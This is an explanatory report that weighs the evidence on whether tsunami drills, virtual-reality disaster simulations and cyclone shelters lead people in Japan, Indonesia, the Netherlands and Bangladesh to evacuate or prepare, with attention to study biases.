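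For people who believe a warning and stay anyway, drills probably help more by giving them practice at setting off than by teaching them where to go, which long-time residents already know.

### Shichigahama, March 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan set off a tsunami that left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Nakamura, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of tsunami drill experience on evacuation behavior*, surveyed adults from badly damaged homes in Shichigahama, a coastal town in Miyagi Prefecture. They analysed answers from 2,314 people who had been in the town that day, of whom 1,560 (67%) had evacuated. They compared those who had taken part in various activities before the disaster with those who had not, adjusting for other differences.

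The odds ratios below come from *東日本大震災被災地域における学際研究により津波避難訓練の有効性を実証* (2018), Tohoku University's press release on the study. The last column converts them to percentages, assuming half of those without the experience would have left.

| Experience before 2011 | Odds ratio for evacuating | 95% interval | Share who would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami drill, all respondents | 1.99 | 1.53 to 2.61 | 67% |
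| Tsunami drill, people in the flooded area | 3.46 | 1.52 to 8.44 | 78% |
| Earthquake drill, lecture or stories about past disasters | 0.86 to 1.16 | Not significant | 46% to 54% |

The 3.46 estimate applies only to people who were in the area that flooded. Its interval is wide, equivalent to between 60% and 89% of people leaving, and includes 1.99, so the study does not establish that drills made more difference there than elsewhere.

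The gain in percentage points also depends on how many people would have left without a drill. If 90% of undrilled people in the flooded area had fled, an odds ratio of 3.46 would mean that 97% of drilled people did. That is a gain of only seven points, but it would cut the share who stayed by about two-thirds.

### Other explanations for the difference

Nobody assigned these residents to drills, and cautious people may be more likely both to attend a drill and to run from a tsunami. Suppose that drills have no effect and that half of a town is cautious. If 80% of cautious people and 50% of the others evacuate, and 70% of cautious people and 30% of the others attend drills, then 71% of drilled people and 59% of undrilled people would evacuate. The odds ratio would be 1.7, most of the way to the figure for Shichigahama, only because cautious people were more likely to attend.

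The results for lectures and earthquake drills are some evidence against this explanation. Cautious people would presumably have attended those too, yet attendees were no more likely to evacuate.

Members of the same team later analysed answers from 15,935 people across Miyagi, 46% of whom had evacuated. People who had taken part in tsunami drills were again more likely to have evacuated, but this time so were those who had taken part in earthquake drills or heard about past disasters from family or acquaintances. Perhaps all of these help a little and the first survey was too small to detect the weaker effects, or perhaps they all partly reflect how seriously a person takes disasters.

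Location could also inflate the result. Towns hold tsunami drills near the sea, where people have the most reason to run, whereas earthquake drills make sense anywhere. This might explain why only tsunami drills predicted evacuation in Shichigahama. Looking only at people in the flooded area only partly solves the problem, because that area can include both a house on the harbour and one that the water barely reached. In the larger survey, about half the participants lived in municipalities with no coast. Excluding them made little difference to the results, though a coastal municipality can stretch far inland.

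Both surveys could question only survivors, which inflates the evacuation rate but does not necessarily distort the comparison between drilled and undrilled people. Suppose 800 of 1,000 drilled people leave, and 600 of 1,000 undrilled people do. The odds of leaving are 4 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.7. If the wave kills half of those who stayed in each group, the odds among survivors rise to 8 and 3, and the ratio is still 2.7. But if the drilled people live closer to the sea and the wave kills three-quarters of those who stayed, compared with half in the undrilled group, their odds rise to 16 and the ratio doubles to 5.3. The surveys would instead understate the ratio if drilled people who stayed were more likely to survive than undrilled people who stayed, for instance because they knew which buildings were tall enough.

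Both surveys also relied on people's memories. People in Shichigahama answered 20 months after the tsunami, and those in the larger survey answered two to five years after it. People who fled successfully may be more likely to remember a drill and credit it, which would inflate the apparent effect of drills. Ordinary forgetting would shrink that effect by putting some people in the wrong group, drilled or undrilled. The larger survey also did not ask when people left, so its evacuees may include some who moved out days later because the power or water was off.

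If drilled residents prompted their neighbours to evacuate, the surveys would understate the effect of drills, because those neighbours would count as undrilled people who left. But the biases that exaggerate the effect look stronger, so the true odds ratio for tsunami drills is probably between 1 and 1.99.

Schmöcker and colleagues found something similar in the survey they used to study the influence of neighbours. Being prepared had the second-largest effect on evacuating, about three-quarters as large as that of hearing the warning. They call this strong evidence for drills, but their measure of preparation also includes knowing the routes and shelters, which people can learn without a drill.

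### What the dead had practised

Unlike the other studies, *A Study on Evacuation Behaviors in the 2011 Great Japan Earthquake* (Yun and Hamada, 2012) included information about people who died. Weathernews, a Japanese weather company, had asked people online what they did during the disaster and what friends and relatives who died had done. Yun and Hamada used answers about 522 survivors and 631 dead or missing people from the flooded areas. The table shows the most advanced preparation each person had made, excluding those for whom it was unknown.

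| Preparation | Survivors | Dead or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in disaster training | 66 (14%) | 49 (16%) |
| Had walked the evacuation route | 23 (5%) | 10 (3%) |
| Knew the route | 48 (10%) | 40 (13%) |
| Knew the evacuation site | 52 (11%) | 92 (30%) |
| Unprepared | 276 (59%) | 116 (38%) |

Survivors were no more likely to have had training than those who died. The odds ratio for survival, calculated from the counts, was 0.87 (interval about 0.58 to 1.30). On the full preparedness scale, those who died scored higher than the survivors.

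These figures don't show that preparing for a tsunami is dangerous. Where ages were known, only 3% of the survivors were 60 or older, compared with 46% of the dead, because the survivor data came from people who answer surveys on their phones. If older people were better prepared but slower uphill, that alone could produce the pattern. Preparation was also unknown for half of the dead. Friends and relatives answering for the dead may have assumed that a lifelong resident knew where to go, while survivors could say they didn't know.

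Yun and Hamada conclude that walking the route was the most effective preparation, but only 33 people were in that group, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also suggest that training failed to help because most of it covered earthquakes and fires, which would fit the results from Shichigahama.

Whether people evacuated at all made a much clearer difference. Among those whose timing was known, 11% of the survivors had not evacuated, compared with 48% of the dead. Yun and Hamada found that traffic was the most common obstacle in accounts of what had held people back (26%), followed by helping others (22%). A drill in which everyone walks to the shelter on a quiet day would not include either obstacle.

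### A light earthquake in Cilegon

Evidence from Indonesia seems at first to contradict the Miyagi surveys. On 23 January 2018, people in Cilegon, an industrial city on the coast of Java, felt light shaking from a magnitude 6.4 earthquake. There was no tsunami and no warning of one. Lestari, Jibiki and colleagues (2021), in *People’s Response to Potential Natural Hazard-Triggered Technological Threats after a Sudden-Onset Earthquake*, surveyed 380 households that had felt the earthquake and found that 29% had gone to an evacuation point.

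Of the households, 32.8% had ever joined a drill or another activity to reduce disaster risk. The share was 40.0% among those that evacuated and 29.9% among those that did not, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Lestari and colleagues conclude that taking part was not related to evacuating.

By the same figures, about 35% of households that had taken part evacuated, compared with 26% of the rest. The odds ratio is about 1.6, with an interval from just under 1 to 2.5. That range includes both no effect and the 1.99 from Shichigahama, so the two surveys are compatible. "Any activity" covers much more than tsunami drills, which would dilute any effect of the drills. When the shaking is light, some well-trained people may sensibly stay where they are, although Lestari and colleagues argue that people in Cilegon should head for high ground without waiting for a warning.

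Households that knew about local disaster groups and programmes were significantly more likely to evacuate, whether or not they had taken part. Lestari and colleagues suggest they might have seen banners advertising the activities. But a banner seems unlikely to have more effect than a drill. People who notice such things are probably also more inclined to evacuate, and the same would apply to people who attend drills.

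### Schools and the ShakeOut

The most striking story in favour of drills comes from the Japanese city of Kamaishi. Nearly 1,000 people died there in the 2011 tsunami, but only 5 of the city's 3,244 schoolchildren did, according to Yun and Hamada. Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University, had taught evacuation in Kamaishi for years. The children's escape became known as the miracle of Kamaishi.

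The training may well have saved lives, but comparing the children with the city's adults exaggerates its effect. The earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when many children were with teachers who could order them to leave. Children can also run, while nearly two-thirds of those who died in the disaster were over 60. A fairer comparison would be with children at untrained schools on the same coast. There were probably many such schools, since about 38% of schools in areas expected to flood had held no tsunami drill, according to a government report that Tohoku University cites.

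Belonging to an organisation may help adults too. Goto (2020), in *Features of Tsunami Evacuation of Organizations and Individuals*, found that people working for organisations in one part of Ishinomaki, a city in Miyagi, died at a lower rate than the area's residents. The workers may have drilled more, but they were also probably younger and had managers to tell them to evacuate.

Earthquake drills are harder to judge, because people have to act within seconds and seldom remember exactly what they did. The first Great ShakeOut, held in Southern California at 10 a.m. on 13 November 2008, was the largest earthquake drill in American history up to that time. Participants practised "drop, cover and hold", which means getting down, sheltering under something sturdy and holding on to it. *Who Participates in the Great ShakeOut?* (Adams, Karlin and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent five months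 after the drill to all 18,411 people who had registered for it. Of the 2,052 who completed the survey, only 71% had done the drill.

People who had done the drill and little else knew more about what to do in an earthquake than those who had done almost nothing, but they had no greater self-efficacy. Those who had also practised a disaster plan, attended meetings and helped others prepare scored higher on both. The self-efficacy questions asked about storing water and food and making a communication plan, which the drill doesn't cover, so the drill may still have made people more confident about taking cover. The people who did more to prepare may also have been more confident to begin with.

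Adams and colleagues did not measure what anyone did in a later earthquake. *Communicating with children and adolescents about the risk of natural disasters* (Midtbust, Dyregrov and Djup, 2018) reports the same gap in research on schools. Many American schools have to hold earthquake drills, but it was not known whether children who do well in a drill also do the right thing in a real event. Most of the studies the paper discusses found that such programmes had no significant effect on children's fear, although about half the participants in one Save the Children programme reported more worry.

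A drill can make a wrong or incomplete action automatic as easily as a right one. Adams and colleagues cite a survey in which the most common mistaken belief among Southern Californians was that a doorway is the safest place in a building, which is outdated advice. Someone who rehearsed that as a child may head for the doorway before remembering the newer rule. On a coast, people need to "drop, cover and hold" and then move to high ground. A school that ends its drill when the imaginary shaking stops leaves its pupils without practice in evacuating.

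### Announced, surprise and single-person drills

Organisers can expect more people to take part if they announce a drill, but the announcement spares participants the hardest decision. People in the ShakeOut knew the date and the minute, so they didn't have to work out whether the danger was real or whether to leave a half-cooked meal. A surprise drill tests those steps, as the unannounced cinema and theatre evacuations did. Surprise drills are harder to run in a whole town, because people may get hurt rushing and a siren that turns out to be a test may make the next one less convincing. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the week but not the hour.

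An organiser might also vary where people start and where they go. In Okitsu, more than 40% of survey respondents said they would collect their child from school before evacuating, which a weekend drill with the family at home doesn't test. Drills that always use the same shelter also rely on that shelter being safe. Sun and colleagues cite a count in which the 2011 tsunami flooded 16% of 2,023 shelters along the Tohoku coast. One of Katada's rules in Kamaishi was not to fully trust any official estimate of the danger.

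How often people need to practise is unknown, and Tohoku University's release lists this as a question for later research. Holding more drills may only bring out the same people. In a 2014 survey of neighbourhood disaster groups in Miyagi, also cited in the release, 61% had held evacuation drills, but in most of those groups no more than about half the residents took part.

The village of Okitsu had run disaster education through its school since 2005, and experts had warned that a 12-metre tsunami could arrive within 18 minutes of a major earthquake nearby. When officials issued a tsunami warning and evacuation order there on 11 March 2011, 26.9% of residents went to a shelter, compared with 5.9% across the prefecture. Sun and colleagues credit the village's preparation, though its exposed position gave people more reason to leave than in much of the prefecture. Even so, most residents stayed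 put. Ten months later, 81% of respondents said a big earthquake would prompt them to evacuate, but this figure is not strictly comparable with the 2011 evacuation rate because that earthquake was hundreds of kilometres away.

Sun and colleagues proposed a drill for one person at a time. An evacuee, usually an older resident, walks to a shelter with a GPS device that records the route and the time. Researchers feed these into a computer simulation of the evacuation and show the result in a film, so people learn how long the walk takes them. In the Okitsu survey, almost 90% of respondents thought they could reach a shelter within 18 minutes, whereas people in Tohoku had taken nearly 30, including the time before they set off. The drill doesn't measure the delay at home, which is the larger problem for many people. Participants also don't see their neighbours leaving, as they would in a group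 drill.

Researchers have run the drill 58 times in Okitsu. In interviews with 163 people, 70% were familiar with it and 22% wanted to try it. It may therefore reach some people who avoid group drills, but these figures measure interest, not evacuation. At 2:06 a.m. on 14 March 2014, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck the Seto Inland Sea. *Tsunami Evacuation Behavior of Costal Residents in Kochi Prefecture* (Sun, Nakai and colleagues, 2014) describes how residents of Okitsu and another coastal village, Mangyo, went to higher ground in case a tsunami followed. They left without waiting to see a wave, as drills are meant to teach, but they expect a devastating tsunami one day and might have gone without any practice.

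People who have drilled may use only part of what they learned. Univ Journal reports a survey on a later evacuation. About 6% of respondents had joined a comprehensive drill, and among households with that experience, 15.5% said they had used it and another 37.6% said they had used some of it.

### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether drills cause people to evacuate, researchers would have to assign them by lottery, and to whole neighbourhoods rather than individuals, because a drilled household may bring its neighbours along. Half the neighbourhoods on a stretch of coast could hold a tsunami drill this year, while the others hold an earthquake drill of the same length and get their tsunami drill a few years later. No town can drill everyone at once, so the lottery would only determine the order. A further group could do single-person drills, which would help separate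 the effect of knowing the route from the effect of seeing others leave.

At the next tsunami warning, the researchers would compare everyone in the two sets of neighbourhoods, including people who skipped the drill. Comparing only those who attended would reintroduce self-selection bias. They would also need to start from a list of residents, so that the comparison included people who died.

Observers or cameras at the foot of each evacuation route could record departures. Phone data might also help, but only if researchers can follow individual phones, as in the study of Hurricane Irma. Togawa, Sato and Imamura (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Mobile Space Statistics Data and Questionnaire Survey Data*, tried to detect evacuation after a tsunami in November 2016 from the number of phones in each area, but the raw counts mostly showed where people gather on an ordinary day.

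The trial could be a manageable size. If 30% of people leave without a drill, an odds ratio of 1.99 would raise that to 46% among those who attend. If half the residents attended, 38% of the whole neighbourhood would leave. Detecting that eight-point difference reliably would take about 550 people in each group if they all decided independently. Neighbours tend to act alike, so a more realistic number is around 3,300 in each group, or 33 neighbourhoods of 100 people. If the true effect is half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many.

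The researchers might have to wait years for a warning. But tsunamis reached parts of Japan's Pacific coast in 2011, 2016 and 2025. A tsunami from a distant earthquake can put hundreds of neighbourhoods under a warning at once, often without doing much harm.

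## Virtual-reality floods and other simulated disasters

In a drill, people practise leaving but don't see flooded streets or falling furniture. Virtual reality can show them these dangers. The user wears a headset that fills their view with a computer-generated scene and tracks their head movements, so they can look around a flooded living room. In mixed reality, the user still sees the real room, with computer images added to it, such as a bookcase toppling over.

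### Experience without the harm

The idea of simulating disasters comes from studies of real ones, whose survivors often prepare more for the next. *Prevention, Adaptation, and Threat Denial* (Zaalberg, Midden and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 516 people in the Netherlands, some of them flood victims. The victims worried more than the others, felt more vulnerable and expected a future flood to be more severe. A simulation might have some of these effects on people who have never seen a flood.

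A simulated flood could move people to act in at least three ways. It might make a flood easier to picture and more upsetting to think about, convince people that one could happen to their own home, or let them practise coping. Practice is probably the most useful to someone who already believes a warning, while vivid scenes and a sense of vulnerability, like fear appeals, do more for people who doubt the danger.

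Even real experience of a hazard is only weakly related to how risky people think it is. *The antecedents of risk perception in the context of natural hazards* (Theodorou, Milani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 127 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16 between the two. In a town where half the people had been through a flood and half rated floods a high risk, that correlation would mean that 58% of those with experience rated the risk high, compared with 42% of the rest. Some people who have coped with one flood expect the next to be easy. Negative emotions were much more strongly correlated with perceived risk (0.46), though fear may be a result of seeing a hazard as risky as well as a cause.

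The analysis measured perceived risk, not preparation, and did not test simulations. Its results give some reason to think that a simulated flood has to upset people to have much effect, but they don't show whether upset people go on to prepare, for example by buying sandbags.

### A dike breach and sixteen sandbags

*Living Behind Dikes* (Zaalberg and Midden, 2013) reports an early test. Participants saw a dike break and water flood their virtual home, either in an interactive 3D simulation or as a film or slides. Those who used the interactive version searched more for information and were more motivated to evacuate and buy flood insurance. Part of the effect seemed to come from a greater sense of being there. The comparison groups also watched a flood, so the experiment isolates the effect of interactivity, although no participant had to evacuate or pay for insurance.

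Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022), in *After the virtual flood*, came closer to measuring behaviour by having people spend money in a game. In October 2020, 108 people from the Amsterdam area put on headsets in a laboratory. They stacked 16 virtual sandbags in front of a house, then stood inside it and watched rubbish bins float down the street. Then they used a torch to look around the neighbours' house, which had no sandbags or power and had belongings floating in the living room. The session took about 15 minutes, including instructions.

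Afterwards they played a game in which they owned a house for 25 years with a 1% chance of a flood each year, or about a 22% chance of at least one flood over the whole period. They had savings in an invented currency and could spend up to 15,000 units of it on protection that reduced flood damage. A comparison group of 276 people played the same game online without seeing the virtual flood.

Of the people who went through the virtual flood, 14% spent nothing on protection, compared with 25% of the comparison group. The difference is 11 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 19. In a statistical model of all the spending choices, the effect was about the same as the average effect of a fear appeal, at 0.23 to 0.32 standard deviations depending on which other differences the researchers adjusted for.

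Participants had little real money at stake. One of them, drawn at random, would receive 1% of their final balance, or between €150 and €650. Spending 10,000 units on protection would reduce the winner's payment by €100, but each participant had about a 1 in 100 chance of winning at most. The expected cost of protection was therefore a euro or less, far below the cost of a real flood barrier.

The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. Those who came to the laboratory were less worried about catching Covid-19 and slightly less averse to risk than those who stayed at home. More cautious people should spend more on protection, so this difference may have hidden some of the effect. A larger problem is that the headset group had just spent 15 minutes protecting a house from a flood in a university laboratory and could easily guess what the researchers hoped they would do next.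 Mol and colleagues suggest adding a group that puts on the headset but sees no flood. Such a group would also show how much of the effect comes from the headset's novelty.

Four weeks later, 78 of the 108 played the game again. They appeared to spend less than before, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.11). They also did not spend significantly more than the comparison group had (p = 0.30). The effect could have lasted or mostly faded. The comparison group did not play a second time, so the researchers could not separate fading from what people learn by playing twice.

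Participants did not appear to prepare more at home. Just after the virtual flood, they reported an average of 2.4 flood-protection measures that they had installed or intended to install. Four weeks later the average was 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the drop was real, it probably came from abandoned intentions, since people rarely remove a flood barrier within a month. Mol and colleagues were not surprised by the lack of new measures, because they had given participants no information about protecting their homes and many such measures require altering the building.

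It is unclear why people spent more after the virtual flood. They thought a flood more likely and more damaging than before, but those whose estimates rose most did not spend detectably more in the game. People who became more worried may have spent more, but the link was not significant after adjusting for other differences, and on average participants were no more worried than before. They were also no more confident than the comparison group that they could protect a home, or that protection would work, despite having stacked 16 sandbags and seen the difference next door. Moving virtual sandbags with a controller may not feel much like practice, because the bags weigh nothing and are already filled and in the garden.

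### A fire blanket or the money

*Playing with fire* (Jansen, Snijders and Willemsen, 2020) compared a virtual kitchen fire with a one-page information sheet among 242 Dutch adults who did not own a fire blanket, and offered them a real safety product. The headset group were watching television in a virtual house when the smoke alarm went off. They could put out the burning fat with a fire blanket, throw water on it (which caused a flash fire) or run. If they stayed too long, they heard a toddler crying upstairs. Each headset user played twice, to practise both putting out the fire and escaping.

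The researchers had promised each participant €25. At the end they offered a choice between the full amount and €12.50 plus a fire blanket worth €20. The virtual fire made people more likely to take the blanket or the safety leaflets on a table, even after the researchers accounted for changes in what people knew and felt.

The virtual fire also left people knowing less about fire safety than the information sheet did, and less confident that they could deal with a fire. The researchers had expected the fall in confidence, and thought it might be useful because people tend to underestimate kitchen fires, but they had not expected the gap in knowledge. If they had evaluated the two methods with a quiz, as many studies do, they would have preferred the sheet.

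This is better evidence of action than spending in a game, but the offer came minutes after the fire and participants could take the blanket home with them. People who have to remember to buy one later may not do so. The researchers also assigned whole days to one method or the other, so some of the difference could reflect who was free on which day. Four weeks later they asked participants about fire prevention at home, but they did not analyse the answers in the paper.

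### Nine people in an office

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed reality drills of indoor earthquake safety considering seismic damage*, used mixed reality to simulate an earthquake in an ordinary office. Nine volunteers each did three drills, more than a month apart. In one, the virtual furniture stood still, as in an ordinary drill. In another, bookcases rocked and parts of the ceiling fell. In the last, the headset also coloured safe areas of the floor green and dangerous ones red.

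| Drill, in the order people did them | Average time to finish taking cover | Reached the safe zone |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 13.2 seconds | 1 of 9 |
| Simulated damage | 16.9 seconds | 0 of 9 |
| Simulated damage with guidance | 9.6 seconds | 8 of 9 |

Simulated damage alone seems to have made people slower. They hesitated, and most ended up in an open corner, away from the bookcases but with nothing over their heads. Xu and colleagues think this is closer to how people behave in a real earthquake. The slowdown was barely significant (p = 0.044) and would not be significant after adjusting for the three comparisons between drills.

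The result with guidance is clearer, because a rise from none to eight out of nine is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. Everyone did the drills in the same order, so by the last one they had practised twice in that room, which may have made them faster. But practice probably doesn't explain why they chose the right place, because the first drill had not helped them find it in the second.

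Xu and colleagues conclude that guidance improves people's ability to stay safe and that participants learned what to do. But the drill only shows that people go to a green patch on the floor when they can see one, and they won't be wearing a headset that displays it when a real earthquake starts. The researchers could have tested whether participants had learned anything by running a fourth drill without the colours, preferably in a different room.

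### Weeks and months later

Several studies have followed people for longer, mostly with questionnaires. Calisanie, Sansuwito and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Virtual Reality Simulation Training on Earthquake Preparedness Knowledge*, trained 400 rural volunteers in West Java, half with five virtual-reality sessions and half with lectures, demonstrations and discussions. Average scores for earthquake preparedness practices rose from 10.2 to 15.7 in the virtual-reality group and were still 14.9 three months later. In the other group, they rose from 10.1 to 11.2, then fell to 10.9.

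The gap at three months is about 2.6 standard deviations, nearly five times the average effect on behaviour in the 2024 meta-analysis by Amberson and colleagues. An effect that large calls for caution. The groups were not random, and the practices were self-reported. The published scoring rule also gives one point for either "yes" or "no" on questions such as whether people have prepared an emergency bag, so a person without a bag would score as well as a person with one, though this may be a misprint. Calisanie and colleagues say later research should check whether people stock emergency kits or take part in drills.

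Much of the other research involved students and health workers. In a randomised trial, *The effect of virtual reality based disaster training on disaster preparedness*, nursing students who trained in virtual reality scored higher on preparedness than those with standard training, and still did at follow-up. *Scoping Review of Virtual Reality (VR)-Based Disaster Mitigation Education* lists other randomised trials, including one with groups of 32 and 35 nurses and one with groups of 22 and 25 students. These trials measured knowledge, confidence or how prepared people thought they were. None of the studies recorded what people had bought or changed at home weeks later.

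Knowledge can last longer after a simulation than after reading. Jansen and colleagues describe an experiment by Luca Chittaro in which some people played through a virtual plane crash and others read a safety card. Both groups knew about the same amount immediately afterwards, but a week later the players knew more.

### Too mild, too frightening or too specific

Of the people who went through the virtual flood in Amsterdam, 44% said it was less severe than they had expected, and this group spent less on protection than the others. Mol and colleagues suspect that such people might spend less than if they had never seen the simulation. Seeing water a foot deep with a footstool floating in it could reassure someone who had imagined a torrent. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who expected a terrible flood may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

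The same technology overwhelms other people. One of the nine volunteers in the office was too afraid to finish the last drill. In *Bridging the Awareness–Action Gap in Disaster Preparedness*, an interview study, nursing students described the psychological burden of virtual disasters. Some became more aware of the danger without changing what they did, and repeated exposure made the danger feel less urgent. Designers therefore can't simply make the scene more frightening each time people get used to it, especially when the audience includes survivors of real floods.

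A simulation may also prepare people for only one version of a disaster. Sandbags help against shallow water, but a household that has rehearsed stacking them might stay to do so when a dike has failed and it should leave. Real experience may narrow people's preparation similarly. According to Jansen and colleagues, the Dutch flood victims were more willing than other people to take steps such as tying up curtains to keep them dry, but no more willing to put sandbags in front of the house. They had more faith in limiting the damage than in keeping the water out. No study appears to have tested whether virtual floods have this effect. Varying the water's depth, the time of day and the right response would be a sensible precaution.

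Xu and colleagues also warn that unrealistic damage could teach people the wrong response. They checked their simulation against tests of real bookcases on a shaking table, a more direct check than most designers of virtual floods can make. The simulation correctly predicted whether a bookcase would fall in 80 of 84 cases.

### Headsets, films and leaflets

Virtual reality is slow to deliver. At 15 minutes per person, one headset can serve 32 people in an eight-hour day, so ten headsets would need about a month to reach 10,000 adults. A council could post a leaflet to all of them in a day. If the leaflet got only 1% of them to prepare, 100 people would do so. Ten headsets at a weekend fair would reach 640 people, and about one in six would have to prepare to match that. Some people can't take part or can't finish. The Amsterdam study excluded people who wore glasses or had migraine or epilepsy,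 and three people in the kitchen-fire study stopped because of nausea.

A film reaches far more people than a headset, so the case for a headset depends on how much more effective it is. Zaalberg and Midden's simulation motivated people more than film and slides did. Mol and colleagues cite an experiment on influenza in which virtual reality raised people's intention to get vaccinated more than a video or an illustrated story on a tablet. Neither result shows how many more people would act, which a council would need to know to compare costs.

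Headsets make more sense where people already gather. ISPR's *VR for flood risk communication* (2026) describes a portable virtual flood for classrooms and public events. Children who try it often draw the adults with them into the conversation, and it has also started discussions among elected officials. It is too early to measure any lasting effect on behaviour.

A phone may be enough to teach some skills. Jansen and colleagues cite another of Chittaro's experiments, in which people who learned to put on a life jacket with a mobile virtual-reality app then did better with a real one than people who had studied a printed safety card.

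## Shelters, transport and default settings that make acting easier

Someone who has rehearsed an evacuation still needs somewhere to go and a way to get there. PreventionWeb's *Why disaster risk communication* describes research by the charity BBC Media Action on severe floods in Somalia in late 2023. Nearly all the participants, who included displaced people living in camps, had received warnings. Most had found them relevant and timely, but most did not follow the advice. Some distrusted the information or thought forecasting the weather went against their religion. Others lacked the resources to do what the warnings recommended, or feared they would be unsafe if they left their settlement. PreventionWeb doesn't report how many people gave each reason, but a better-worded warning would do little for those who lacked the resources to act on it.

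### When staying is a reasonable choice

On the night of 15 November 2007, Cyclone Sidr hit south-western Bangladesh with a storm surge of up to six metres. About three months later, Paul (2008), in *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders*, surveyed 257 household heads in the four worst-hit districts. In 33% of the households, someone had taken shelter away from home. The other 172 household heads gave these reasons, among others:

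| Reason for staying | Share of those who stayed |
|---|---|
| No shelter in the area | 27% |
| Nearest shelter too far away | 20% |
| Disbelief after a false tsunami warning two months earlier | 19% |
| Shelter already full | 17% |
| Fear of theft | 15% |
| Doubt that the shelter would survive the storm | 12% |
| Confidence in their own house | 12% |
| Trust in the embankments | 10% |

The figures for missing, distant or full shelters add up to 64%, though some people gave more than one reason. The 17% who found the shelter full (about 29 people) had set out and had to turn back. If we count them, 44% of households tried to leave.

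Among people who lived within a mile of a public shelter, 52% evacuated, compared with 8% of those farther away. Villages far from a shelter may differ in other ways, such as how well the warning reached them, but distance alone could explain much of the gap. Nearly all evacuees walked, and about 41% of those who were warned got the order to leave less than an hour before the storm arrived. Few people can walk five miles in an hour in good weather, and small children and cyclone winds would slow them further.

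Animals also keep people at home. The evacuation rate was 27% among households with livestock and 40% among those without. A family that loses its cow may lose its savings and part of its income, and nobody will compensate it.

Many people in Paul's survey doubted the warning, so practical barriers were only part of the problem. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* (Alam, 2026) gives a better picture of people who believe warnings. It reports later interviews with 362 household heads aged 59 or over on the Bangladeshi coast. Although 94% said they trusted warnings, 37% had stayed at home in the most recent severe cyclone. More than four-fifths of those who stayed must therefore have said they trusted warnings. About half of those who stayed lived in sturdy houses and had less need to leave. The others mentioned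 lost wages, relatives who were hard to move, a lack of vehicles, and theft. One said, "I cannot evacuate alone, especially if it means leaving behind domestic animals." Alam did not choose the participants at random, and younger people might answer differently.

These reasons have to be weighed against the danger of ignoring a signal. *Cyclone Aftermath* (Chowdhury, Choudhury and colleagues) reports that officials issued five "great danger" signals between 1980 and 1991, and that the island of Kutubdia had no major cyclone between 1960 and 1991. At that rate, islanders would hear about 14 such signals in the 31 years between major cyclones. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern, 1993) found, in a survey of 1,123 people, that the 1991 cyclone killed nearly 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building. Ignoring one signal would therefore carry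 about a 1.6% risk of death (22% divided by 14).

That risk is far too high to take for a day's wages if a good shelter is ten minutes away. But a household whose nearest shelter is five miles away and probably full loses the same wages by leaving, and may be no safer on the road. For that household, staying can be the better choice until somebody builds a shelter nearby.

### Bangladesh's cyclone programme

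After a cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people in 1970, the government and the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society set up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme. By 2007 the programme had about 42,700 volunteers, in teams of ten men and five women that each covered one or two villages. According to UNDRR, the United Nations disaster agency, it now has more than 76,000. Villagers choose the volunteers, who are often teachers or community leaders. When a cyclone approaches, the volunteers pass on the warning by megaphone and hand siren and help people reach a shelter. Of those who received the warning before Cyclone Sidr, 73% heard it from volunteers.

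A shelter is of little use if nobody warns people to use it. The village of Char Khali had a shelter at its centre, but neither volunteers nor anyone else announced the warning before Cyclone Sidr, and nobody went to the shelter. The storm killed 74 of the village's 1,043 people.

The shelters are multi-storey buildings with the refuge raised above the surge, and many serve as schools the rest of the year. Their number grew from 44 in 1970 to 2,500 in 2018, and Alam reports that the average distance to a shelter has fallen from four kilometres to about one over three decades. Even if each shelter held 2,500 people, the upper end of Paul's range, together they would have room for only about 6 million of the coast's 35 million inhabitants.

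For livestock, the government built *killas*, earth platforms about six metres high with space for 300 to 400 animals. Families seldom used those far from a village. Many platforms became overgrown and full of snakes, and farmers had to leave their animals there and walk to a separate shelter. Builders later put platforms and shelters on the same site, which Alam reports worked better.

Many women have further reasons to avoid shelters. *Purdah*, the custom of keeping apart from men outside the family, makes it hard for them to go to a crowded hall, and they are expected to look after children and elderly relatives, according to *Lived-Experience of Women’s Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh*. Some of the people Alam interviewed had experienced or heard of harassment in shelters. Paul found that the lack of a separate room for women discouraged families from going. Neither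 survey compared shelters with and without such a room, so we don't know how much one helps.

The same paper states that women made up 93% of those killed in 1991, which is probably much too high. In Chowdhury and colleagues' survey of 2,000 households, 58% of the dead were female. Even so, women and girls died at a rate 42% higher than men and boys.

Conditions inside shelters matter more the earlier people arrive, because a long wait is hard without a toilet or drinking water. Of 25 shelters that the same researchers studied after the 1991 cyclone, only five had a latrine and three had a working well. Before Sidr, some residents of Bagerhat district went to shelters at midday on 14 November, when they expected the storm. When it didn't come, they went home. It struck at about 10:30 the following night, about 34 hours after they had gone to the shelters.

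### How much the shelters explain

Deaths from cyclones in Bangladesh have fallen enormously since 1970. The table gives the range where sources disagree.

| Cyclone | Deaths in Bangladesh | Evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | 300,000 to 500,000 | Under 1% |
| Gorky, 1991 | 67,000 to 139,000 | 31% |
| Sidr, 2007 | 3,363 to 4,234 | 33% to 41% |
| Aila, 2009 | 190 | 26% |
| Bulbul, 2019 | 12 | 2.1 million people |
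| Amphan, 2020 | 26 | No figure |
| Sitrang, 2022 | At least 24 | About 1 million people |
| Hamoon, 2023 | At least 3 | Almost 40,000 people |

The percentages come from surveys, most of which Alam collected. The older death tolls come from a World Bank blog post, Chowdhury and colleagues, and *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* by Haque, Hashizume and colleagues. The figures for 2019, 2022 and 2023 come from early news reports by TRT World (*Cyclone Bulbul death toll rises to 24 in South Asia* and *Deadly Bangladesh cyclone forces million to seek shelter*) and India Today NE (*Cyclone Hamoon crosses Bangladesh's coastal belt killing 3 and injuring 60 others*).

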